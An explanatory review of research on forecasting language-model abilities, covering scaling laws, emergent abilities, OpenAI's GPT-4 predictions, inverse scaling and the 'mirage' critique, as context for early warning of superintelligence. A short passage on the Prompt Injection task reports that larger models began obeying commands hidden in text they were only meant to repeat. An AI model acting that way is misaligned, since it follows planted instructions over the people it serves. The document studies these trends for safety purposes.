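# Can AI progress be forecast well enough to warn of superintelligence? The studies of 2023 and what followed

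## Before 2023: smooth scaling laws and abrupt abilities

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what an AI system will be able to do before anyone has built it. The subject became practically important around 2020, when researchers found that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, improve very regularly as developers give them more computing power. Some researchers expect this line of work to lead to superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. If abilities grow along curves that people can extend into the future, developers and governments may get early warning of a dangerous ability, meaning evidence that it is coming while there is still time to act, but they may get none if abilities arrive in jumps.

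By the end of 2022, researchers had evidence of both smooth and abrupt progress, often from the same models. Models' error in predicting text fell so steadily with size that researchers could extrapolate the trend to larger models. But scores on some tasks stayed near zero across many model sizes and then rose sharply.

### How developers train and score a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The parameters start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token over and over in an enormous amount of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually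 came next more probable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that no programmer tells a model that apples grow on trees, and that developers test for abilities only once training is over. Because a model picks up its facts and skills in training, anyone who wants to know its abilities beforehand has to forecast them.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023), a researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, estimates that training GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times the compute of OpenAI's original GPT of 2018. The two models have nearly the same design, but the first GPT could do simple text labelling and could not generally write coherent prose, while GPT-3 was useful across a wide range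 of language tasks.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Test loss is the average loss over a large body of text that the model did not see in training.

Loss is a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular task, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A metric is the rule that turns the model's outputs on a benchmark into a score. The most common metric is accuracy, the share of answers that are exactly right. A model that guesses at random among four options scores 25 percent on average, which is the floor for such a test. On open questions, like sums, the floor is close to zero. Researchers often use few-shot prompting, which means giving the model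 a few solved examples before the real question, without changing its parameters.

### The straight line

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that test loss falls as a power law in model size, dataset size and training compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of over ten million. Design details, such as the network's width or depth, made little difference within a broad range.

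A scaling law is a fitted formula of this sort. For compute it has the form

*L*(*C*) = *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

where *L* is the loss, *C* the training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to the models they have already trained. Suppose that *b* is 0.05 and that a small model has a loss of 4. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. (The numbers here are for illustration.)

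| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4.00 | 1.8% |
| 10× | 3.57 | 2.8% |
| 100× | 3.18 | 4.2% |
| 1,000× | 2.83 | 5.9% |
| 1,000,000× | 2.00 | 13.5% |

Multiplying the compute by a million halves the loss, so each doubling lowers it by about 3.4 percent. This fits the account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), where each doubling of model or dataset size lowers the loss by only a few percent. The gains are small but regular. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln *L* = ln *a* − *b* ln *C*, the equation of a straight line, so somebody who had trained only the three models in the table that used the least compute could extend the line to predict the loss of the fourth before training it.

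The law has limits. The three ingredients have to grow together, because a shortage of one caps the gain from the others. Some of the unpredictability in text is irreducible, so the line cannot fall to zero. The fitted constants can also be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their fits that a developer with ten times the compute should use about five times the parameters and only about twice the data. Later researchers revised this ratio towards more data, and CSET describes the exact trend of 2020 as superseded but the general idea as intact.

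The scaling law immediately changed the economics of building models. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue that it turned model building from trial and error into something closer to engineering, because a developer could work out in advance what a given loss would cost. Lower loss also correlates with greater usefulness, on average over many tasks, so a company could commit to a very large training run with some confidence that it would get a better model. Ganguli and his co-authors, all at Anthropic, wrote the paper in February 2022 mainly to describe what developers could not be confident about.

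### Three abrupt gains

Their thesis is that large models combine predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities, and they take three examples from published results.

The best-known example is three-digit addition. No version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got more than 1 percent of these sums right. The 13-billion version got 8 percent right, and the 175-billion version got 80 percent. On a graph, accuracy stays near zero over several orders of magnitude of scale, then seems to jump suddenly.

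Another example comes from Gopher, a family of models from the AI company DeepMind, tested on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects such as history, law and mathematics. Every Gopher model below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, a little better than guessing, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60 percent. The last example concerns Google models that write short computer programs. The share of programs that solved the given problem rose very little over a hundredfold increase in model size, then went from 6 to 13 percent when the model roughly doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

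These examples vary in quality as evidence of sudden jumps. The programming score doubled, but from a low base, and 13 percent is still a failing score. The Gopher comparison is between small models and one nearly fifty times larger, so it shows a big improvement but not how abruptly it happened. Addition is the strongest case because it has a measurement partway up the rise, but it too has a gap, with no measurements between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Large models cost so much to train that every curve in this literature has only a handful of data points, and a smooth S-shaped rise can look like a sudden jump when only two or three points fall on the slope.

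A model's average performance can improve smoothly while its performance on a single task changes abruptly. Each task is a tiny part of everything the model might be called on to write, so a sudden change in one barely affects the average. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season's average. They admit that it is not clear when or why these abrupt changes happen.

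They add a difficulty unrelated to steep curves. People can ask a language model anything, so whole areas of competence may go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask about them. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players soon found inputs that got it to discuss any topic they liked, because the game still had GPT-3's full range of abilities. A developer can therefore predict performance perfectly on every benchmark it has and still miss an important ability that none of them measures.

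### BIG-bench: many tasks, many shapes

Three examples could have been selected to fit the pattern. BIG-bench, which published its results in June 2022, tested models of different sizes on over 200 tasks contributed by researchers from many institutions. Bigger models did better on average, but individual tasks varied. Bowman, describing 202 of them, says that performance could improve gradually, improve abruptly, stay level, get worse or vacillate.

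The BIG-bench paper proposed two indicators to measure these shapes, linearity and breakthroughness, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Scores on a task with high linearity rise steadily with scale. On a task with high breakthroughness, they barely rise until models reach a certain size, then jump. Suppose five models of increasing size score 2, 21, 41, 60 and 80 percent on one task, and 2, 3, 4, 5 and 80 percent on another. The total gain is 78 points on each task, but the median step is about 20 points on the first and 1 point on the second. The total gain is therefore about 4 times the median step on the first task and 78 times on the second. Extrapolating from the first four models would give a roughly correct forecast of the fifth model's score on the first task, but one that was far too low on the second.

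Tasks with high breakthroughness included spotting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements from the periodic table, and arithmetic with modified rules. The project also reported that the abrupt leaps disappeared when scorers used smoother metrics that allow partial credit. The small models may have been improving all along, with all-or-nothing scoring hiding their progress. This was only a remark in a very long paper in 2022, but a group at Stanford developed it into a full argument in April 2023.

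### Wei et al. and the word "emergent"

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which gave the phenomenon its name, came out in the same month. Wei, Tay and colleagues, most of them at Google, call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that one could not have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, and that performance typically stays near random up to some threshold of scale, then rises to well above random.

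Under the definition, an ability is absent at small scale, appears suddenly, and does so unpredictably. CSET observes that the one-sentence version mentions only absence. Read literally, that version would cover any skill that grows gradually, such as the abilities professional basketball players have but lacked at the age of five. Unpredictability makes the term relevant to forecasting, but it is also the hardest of the three to show, because it depends on what the forecaster thought to measure.

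Wei and colleagues first plot results for arithmetic, using a BIG-bench task of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). LaMDA, a family of Google models, showed the same pattern on this task, but its scores rose at about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters), about five times as much compute. Wei and colleagues state that the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability.

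A better cautionary example is the benchmark Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example, neither the largest GPT-3 model nor DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with around 5 × 10²³ FLOP, did better than chance. The GPT-3 team suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault, and that a model which reads text in both directions might do better. Google then trained PaLM, which reads in one direction like GPT-3, with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it scored above chance. The earlier scores could not have shown whether the task needed five times more compute or was beyond any amount of it. Wei and colleagues count dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance, and call them prime candidates for future emergence.

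Abilities also depended on factors other than compute. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models trained with more compute did not, possibly because PaLM's training data was better. One study found that training models to follow written instructions helped only those with about 68 billion parameters or more, but another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model. A forecast that an ability requires a given number of FLOP therefore becomes outdated as data and training methods improve.

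Wei and colleagues acknowledge that scoring a long answer as right only when every character matches can make gradual improvement look like emergence. They also measured the loss on the correct answer for six emergent BIG-bench tasks, and found that it improved in small models even where the official score was flat. They did not think this settled the matter, because the loss curves gave no way to tell at what scale the official score would rise, and jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice with no intermediate steps to give credit for. Both points are fair, but the loss result is arguably the paper's most hopeful finding for a forecaster, because it means that models were improving on these tasks before their official scores rose.

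The idea caught on quickly. Wei kept a running list in *137 emergent abilities of large language models* and invited readers to send in any he had missed. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept from physics to computer science, reports more than 5,500 citations of the original paper.

### Why this worried safety researchers

The worry that nobody would see advanced AI coming is older than scaling laws. Its best-known statement is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an October 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability. Yudkowsky (2017) starts from an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke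 entered the room. Five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when they were coughing. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference.

On Yudkowsky's reading, people in that room have evidence of a fire but lack social permission to act on it. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that AI will produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that works like an alarm. People will be able to dismiss each milestone by saying that the task turned out to be easier than they had thought, as happened with chess in 1997. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the essay's warning that people who wait for agreement will not act "until it's too late to help much,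 in the best case".

The essay also argues at length that experts cannot time breakthroughs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a self-sustaining uranium reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. When Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident could not happen within two years, he got silence and then two tentative answers. He also cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median forecast put full automation 121 years away under one wording of the question and 44 years away under another.

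He picked the anecdotes because the experts in them were wrong, so they don't show how often experts are wrong. Readers of the essay also objected to the survey comparison: the people who gave the later date had first answered questions about a series of occupations, and may have pushed their last answer back to stay consistent. Another reader explained the underlying logic more clearly than the anecdotes do. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up should expect 20 more rolls at the start, and should still expect 20 more just before the roll that ends it. If progress depends on insights that arrive like that, watching it does not shorten the estimate of the time remaining.

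Yudkowsky had complained that talk of distant AGI rested on no model of progress at all. Scaling laws seemed to partly answer him by providing an equation that made checkable predictions. Emergent abilities undercut much of that answer. In one respect they made the problem worse than his essay had supposed. He expected visible warning signs that people would argue about, but there are no such signs when performance stays at chance level until an ability appears.

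In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (January 2022), Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, applies to machine learning the physicist Philip Anderson's idea that enough change in quantity becomes a change in kind. A little uranium does nothing special, for example, but enough of it packed together makes a nuclear reaction. Steinhardt lists four such shifts in machine learning. Cheap storage made learning from data practical around 1995, and cheap computing did the same for deep neural networks around 2015. Few-shot prompting appeared in 2020, followed in 2021 by "grokking", in which a small network that has memorised its training examples suddenly begins to solve unseen ones after perhaps a hundred times more training. The gaps between these dates shrink, so anyone who extrapolates trends should extrapolate this one too and expect trends to break more and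 more often.

The argument is neat, but four cases picked by one author make a weak trend, as Steinhardt concedes in a footnote on selection and recency. The first two cases also concern what researchers could afford rather than new abilities in a model. Steinhardt does not give up on extrapolation, and says that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far. But he expects future systems to fail in ways that present ones do not, and wants people to prepare for failures that no current measurement shows.

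By April 2023 Bowman could present this mix of smooth scaling and unpredictable abilities as a view that developers of these models reasonably widely shared. He wrote that a lab investing in a larger model is "buying a mystery box". It can be confident of getting valuable new abilities, but can predict little about which ones or what it would need to do to deploy them responsibly. In one of his examples, OpenAI seems to have discovered GPT-3's ability to do few-shot learning on practical tasks only after training it. In another, GPT-3 had been in wide public use for several months before anyone found that prompting it to write out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, made it better at hard problems.

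### What an early warning would have to meet

Whether progress is smooth matters only indirectly for safety, though people on both sides of this discussion tended to argue about it. Progress can be smooth but too fast for anyone to respond to, and an ability that appears abruptly can be foreseeable a year earlier from some other measurement. A usable early warning has to meet three conditions.

Forecasting an ability requires a measurable signal before the ability exists. Accuracy on Word in Context gave no such signal, because it stayed at chance until the model that succeeded. The loss on correct answers in the six BIG-bench tasks was a better signal. Chain-of-thought reasoning gave no warning because no one was measuring it. As CSET puts it, we cannot predict capabilities that we did not think to measure in the first place.

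Forecasters must be able to extrapolate the signal with known error. An error in predicting the compute needed for an ability is also an error in predicting when it will arrive. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, the fivefold gap in compute between the GPT-3 and LaMDA thresholds for arithmetic amounts to about fourteen months. A forecaster who applied an accurate curve from one of these model families to the other would have missed by that much, even on a task as simple as adding three-digit numbers. Test loss meets this condition well, but it does not directly measure the abilities that people fear.

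The lead time must also exceed the time needed to act. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who thought alarm about AI premature, had suggested watching for "canaries", milestones that AI would reach as it neared human level. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this works only if there is ample time between reaching those milestones and AGI. The time needed depends on the response, and even finding out whether a danger is real can be slow. By CSET's account, researchers took almost a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 to design and carry out trials of whether such a model helps people plan a biological attack. The trials found no such help, but if they had, the model would have been in public use the whole time.

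## March 2023: OpenAI predicts some of GPT-4's results in advance

Researchers identified all the abrupt gains they described in 2022 by looking back at finished models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had forecast two of the model's results before training ended: its loss on a body of computer code, and how often it could solve short programming problems. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI based both forecasts on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

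Developers normally tune a model's training settings by trying several versions, but a run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat. OpenAI therefore built training methods that behave the same way at very different sizes, so that it could do its tuning on small models. OpenAI made the forecasts partly to check that this had worked. If the large run had missed its predicted loss, that would probably have meant something had gone wrong in training.

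### The loss forecast

OpenAI fitted this formula to its smaller models:

*L*(*C*) = *a* · *C*^*b* + *c*

As before, *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant *c* is the irreducible part of the loss, which the simpler power law leaves out.

The constant matters a great deal over a long extrapolation. Suppose that the true law is 0.5 · *C*^(−0.1) + 1, with compute measured so that the large model has *C* = 1. Models with a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of that compute then have losses of 2.58 and 2.26. Someone who leaves out the constant, and draws a straight line through those two points on a logarithmic graph, will forecast a loss of 1.32 for the large model. Its actual loss is 1.50. (These numbers are only for illustration, since OpenAI did not publish its own.)

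OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The company made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's main training run started, without using partial results from that run. It measured the loss on its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. A model trained on much of the internet may already have seen any public test, and would then score well from memory. Two years later, OpenAI staff still considered the codebase their best test of this kind, according to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a company discussion about a later model.

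OpenAI says that the formula predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy". It supports this with a plot and gives no figure for the error. If the plot is a fair summary, the result is impressive, because the formula extrapolated over four orders of magnitude. But it extended a regularity that Kaplan and colleagues had already found, and loss does not directly measure what a model can do. The forecast of coding ability was the newer and more interesting claim.

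### The forecast of coding ability

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The model writes a Python function for each one, and a computer runs tests to see whether the function works. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged over a set of problems, and found approximately this relationship:

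−(mean log pass rate) = *α* · *C*^(−*k*)

Here *α* and *k* are positive constants that OpenAI fitted to the smaller models. Averaging helps because performance on an individual problem occasionally gets worse as models grow.

OpenAI does not explain why it used the logarithm, but there is a natural reason. To write a correct program, a model must get many tokens right in a row, so its chance of success is roughly the product of its chances on each token. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of losses. If each loss falls as a power law with the same exponent, so does the sum. Hu and colleagues derive a similar formula this way in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), a study of how to forecast an ability from very small success rates.

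The table shows what such a law implies if *k* is 0.15 and the typical pass rate is 5 percent at a thousandth of the large model's compute. (These values are also made up.)

| Compute, relative to the large model | −(mean log pass rate) | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 5.99 | 0.25% |
| 1/10,000 | 4.24 | 1.4% |
| 1/1,000 | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 1.06 | 34% |

The middle column falls by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute. The last column, plotted on a linear scale, stays near zero and then rises steeply. A forecaster who tracked only the pass rate of the two smallest models might easily have concluded that the skill was out of reach.

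The method averages the logarithms of pass rates, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a small model never solves makes the average meaningless. Low pass rates are also hard to measure, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually fail a hundred times in a row. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

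OpenAI then set aside the 15 hardest problems, about a tenth of the benchmark, and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models had done on them. It registered forecasts for GPT-4 before training finished, using only information from before training began. The report includes a plot for one bucket, the third easiest, and OpenAI calls its forecasts for that bucket very accurate. OpenAI says its forecasts for four of the other buckets were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest bucket.

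OpenAI gives no reason for that miss. It may have occurred because the formula for coding, unlike the one for loss, has no irreducible term, so it implies that pass rates approach 100 percent as compute grows. A few badly worded problems, or tests that reject good answers, would then leave a strong model short of its forecast. This would make the error largest on the easiest problems, which matches the results.

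The 15 omitted problems matter more than the miss. By the 2022 definition, an emergent ability is one that smaller models lack, but OpenAI included only problems that the smaller models could already solve occasionally. The forecast's success on those problems does not show whether anyone could have predicted success on problems the smaller models never solved, where there was nothing to extrapolate from. OpenAI hypothesised that the power law holds for every problem in HumanEval, but it could not check this on the hardest ones.

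OpenAI also did not forecast GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, the figure most readers would look up. GPT-4 solved 67.0 percent of the problems, against 48.1 percent for GPT-3.5. The mean log pass rate that OpenAI did forecast does not convert directly into such a score. If a model passes one problem 90 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, its ordinary average is 45.5 percent, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 9.5 percent. The second figure depends heavily on the problems the model solves least often.

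### Hindsight Neglect, and tasks where bigger models do worse

OpenAI followed these successes with a counter-example from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. The prize pool was $250,000. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded no first or second prizes, because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failure would have serious real-world consequences. To guard against flukes, they checked entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind that the contestants could not use.

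In the winning task Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether somebody was right to take a bet. The prompt begins with ten solved examples in which people who take good bets win and people who take bad ones lose. In the question the model must answer, the outcome doesn't match the odds. For example, David has a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5, but he was wrong to take the bet because it loses $46.70 on average.

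Small models more or less guess. Somewhat larger ones learn from the examples to answer "yes" when someone wins and "no" when someone loses, and they apply this pattern to David. Every family of models in the contest started near chance, or 50 percent, and had fallen below it by the time training compute reached about 10²² FLOP. Among OpenAI's models, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100 percent.

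Google researchers had already seen a reversal like this in another family. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the contest's tasks to PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Six of the eleven tasks turned out to be U-shaped, meaning that scores fell up to a certain size and then rose. Four still showed inverse scaling, and scores on the remaining one improved throughout. These are PaLM's scores on five of the tasks, in percent:

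| Task | What the model has to do | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument that people often get wrong | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefine | Use a symbol with a new meaning | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
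| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a sum instead of copying an earlier answer | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 |

(The column headings give the number of parameters in billions.)

A forecaster with only the first two PaLM models would have predicted that Hindsight Neglect scores would keep falling. Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier "distractor" task, which here is reading off who won. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor, and large ones do the real task. They call this speculative and did not test it. If they are right, scores fall because medium-sized models have become better at the distractor task, so the decline gives little information about how larger models will score.

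McKenzie and colleagues accept the distractor explanation for some tasks but think others have different causes. On Memo Trap and Redefine, a larger model has memorised the usual wording or meaning more firmly and is less able to set it aside. On Modus Tollens, it may be reproducing a mistake common in human writing. They see less reason to expect performance on these tasks to recover. They also point out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, including Memo Trap, the largest PaLM models still did worse than small ones. GPT-4 did well on several of the contest's tasks, but on Memo Trap it scored below every GPT-3 model.

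They also doubt that GPT-4 belongs on the same curve as GPT-3. OpenAI had disclosed so little that they could not tell whether the version tested on Hindsight Neglect had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a further stage of training that uses human ratings to steer the model's answers. If it had, that stage might have contributed to the jump to 100 percent, along with scale. The PaLM result is better evidence that scale can reverse the trend, because three of its four models came from a single published series and the fourth was trained using the same recipe.

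A small error or a different prompt can also change these shapes. An early version of the Google paper had two of the 62-billion-parameter model's scores swapped, which was enough to change the count of U-shaped tasks in the contest's first round from three to two. When the researchers gave PaLM one example of written-out reasoning and had it write out its own, its Hindsight Neglect scores became 54.9, 56.5, 90.8 and 97.1 percent, and the dip disappeared.

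A trend that reverses for the worse is more troubling for safety. McKenzie and colleagues found one in Prompt Injection, a task where a model must repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Models improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP, by which point they could copy the pattern, then got worse because they began to obey the commands. Anyone who had tested only the smaller models would have seen steady progress towards safe behaviour. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes both U-shaped curves and emergent abilities as structural breaks, where the function that fits the small models does not apply to the large ones.

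Coding may have been easier to forecast than betting because of how the two tests are scored. A HumanEval score depends only on the probability that the model writes a working program. A multiple-choice score also depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the source of the unpredictability in such tests. In Hindsight Neglect, the probability of the wrong answer rose faster than that of the right one for a while.

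### How much an outsider could check

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The GPT-4 Technical Report plots compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's and does not list the fitted constants, so nobody outside the company could recalculate the forecasts or apply the formulas to another model. OpenAI says it registered its HumanEval forecasts in advance but does not say where, and it published them together with the results. Readers had to trust that it had not made other forecasts that failed. It did volunteer one miss and one counter-example, which is some evidence of good faith.

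Even if the reported results are accurate, they cover only one family of models and one skill. OpenAI also trained the smaller models with the same method as GPT-4. A government or a rival lab has no such set of models to work from, so the developer gets the warning first, and others get it only if the developer tells them. The warning was also short, because OpenAI made the loss forecast after GPT-4's training run had started.

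Later work on open models suggests that the approach works, but over a shorter range. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (2025) reports a simple power law between compute and the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, much like OpenAI's, provided that the ratio of training data to parameters stays fixed. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a back-test, in which researchers hide later data, predict them and compare, on Pythia-12B, an open model trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On one benchmark, forecasts of the model's pass rate were useful only when they drew on models within a factor of about 100 of its compute, whereas OpenAI claimed success over a factor of 1,000.

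Tasks also don't all follow one formula, as BIG-bench had already shown. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a neural network that learns the different shapes of their performance curves from past training runs. Across 66 tasks, its accuracy forecasts were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula. Such methods may well improve on OpenAI's, but a method with a low average error across many tasks can still be far off on the task that matters.

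### Forecasts for later models

At the end of its account, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts "across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped other developers would do the same.

Meta came closest in July 2024, with its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of grade-school science questions, in two steps. Meta first trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, and related their compute to their loss on the correct answers. It then related that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The final model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest small model, and did slightly better than Meta had forecast.

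Meta disclosed far more than OpenAI had, including the model's size and compute, and it forecast a plain accuracy score, which people can interpret. But the target was easier, because GPT-4 had already scored 96.3 percent on ARC Challenge, which left little room near the top for a surprise. For the second step Meta also used its older and larger Llama 2 models, whose accuracy at low loss was already known, so only the first step was an extrapolation over the full distance.

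A comparable forecast for a frontier model of 2025 or 2026 is hard to find. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company projects each model's performance from all its earlier ones, and that GPT-4.5 had performed as expected. He called it "the point that lies at that next order of magnitude" (Kantrowitz 2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*). This suggests that OpenAI was still making forecasts internally, but outsiders cannot check their accuracy without the projected scores. In the discussion recorded in *GPT 4.5*, a speaker from OpenAI called test loss predictable but said that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". A model's loss evidently still did not show what the model would be able to do, which the HumanEval forecast had tried to predict.

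Meta made a similar claim in April 2026 about Muse Spark, the first in a new series of models. Fortune (2026) describes the series as a "scaling ladder" on which each generation validates the last before the company trains a larger one. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning, including on tasks that the model had not seen in training. Meta drew these curves from a finished run, and the post includes no scores predicted beforehand. Meta also says that its new training recipe reaches the abilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. A forecast of the compute needed for those abilities, if based on the old recipe, would have been more than ten times too high.

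OpenAI has since changed what it scales. Epoch AI, an AI research group, believes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI got better returns from post-training, the further work that developers do on a model after its main training run. The 2023 plots have training compute on the horizontal axis, so GPT-5 would appear to the left of GPT-4.5 even though it is the more capable model.

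## April 2023: whether abrupt abilities come from the way they are scored

OpenAI's coding forecast used the logarithm of the pass rate, which changed steadily with compute even where the pass rate itself barely moved. In April 2023, three computer scientists at Stanford University explained emergent abilities in general in a similar way. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many of the abrupt gains of 2022 came from how researchers scored the models. In their view, the models had been improving steadily, but researchers had chosen metrics that hid most of the smaller models' improvement.

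"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tries to explain both the sharpness and the unpredictability in the 2022 definition. It keeps the models' answers fixed and changes only the metric. A jump that comes from the models themselves should appear under any reasonable metric, so if it disappears when the metric changes, the metric was responsible.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

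The derivation starts from a scaling law for a family of models with *N* parameters:

Loss(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^*α*

Here *c* is a positive constant and *α* is negative, so the loss falls as models grow. The formula has no irreducible term, which is reasonable for arithmetic, since a sum has only one right answer. A model's loss on a token is −ln *p*, so its probability of getting that token right is

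*p* = exp(−Loss(*N*))

Now suppose that the answer is *L* tokens long, and that the metric gives 1 point if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If each token has the same chance of being right, and an error on one has no effect on the others, then

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L* = exp(−*L* · Loss(*N*))

Neither assumption is true, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the curves that come out look much like the published ones. Their alternative metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Counting replacements only, its expected value is

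edit distance ≈ *L* · (1 − *p*)

This table applies the formulas to four imaginary models and a five-token answer. The last column uses a 20-token answer for comparison.

| *p* | Loss | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Accuracy, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 95% | 82% |

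Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token on average from a five-token answer, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first step adds 14 percentage points to the share of answers that are entirely correct, and the second adds 42. The effect is much stronger with 20-token answers, where three of the four models look nearly useless and the last gets most answers right.

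Small tests make this worse. The model with *p* = 0.5 gets about 3 percent of five-token answers right, so on a test of ten questions it has a 73 percent chance of scoring zero. If it does, a researcher would probably record that it can't do the task. On a test of a thousand questions it would get about 31 right, enough to show some ability. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution. A test's resolution is the smallest success rate it can distinguish from zero, which is about one divided by the number of questions. They also blame the scarcity of large models, which leaves few measurements in the range where scores rise.

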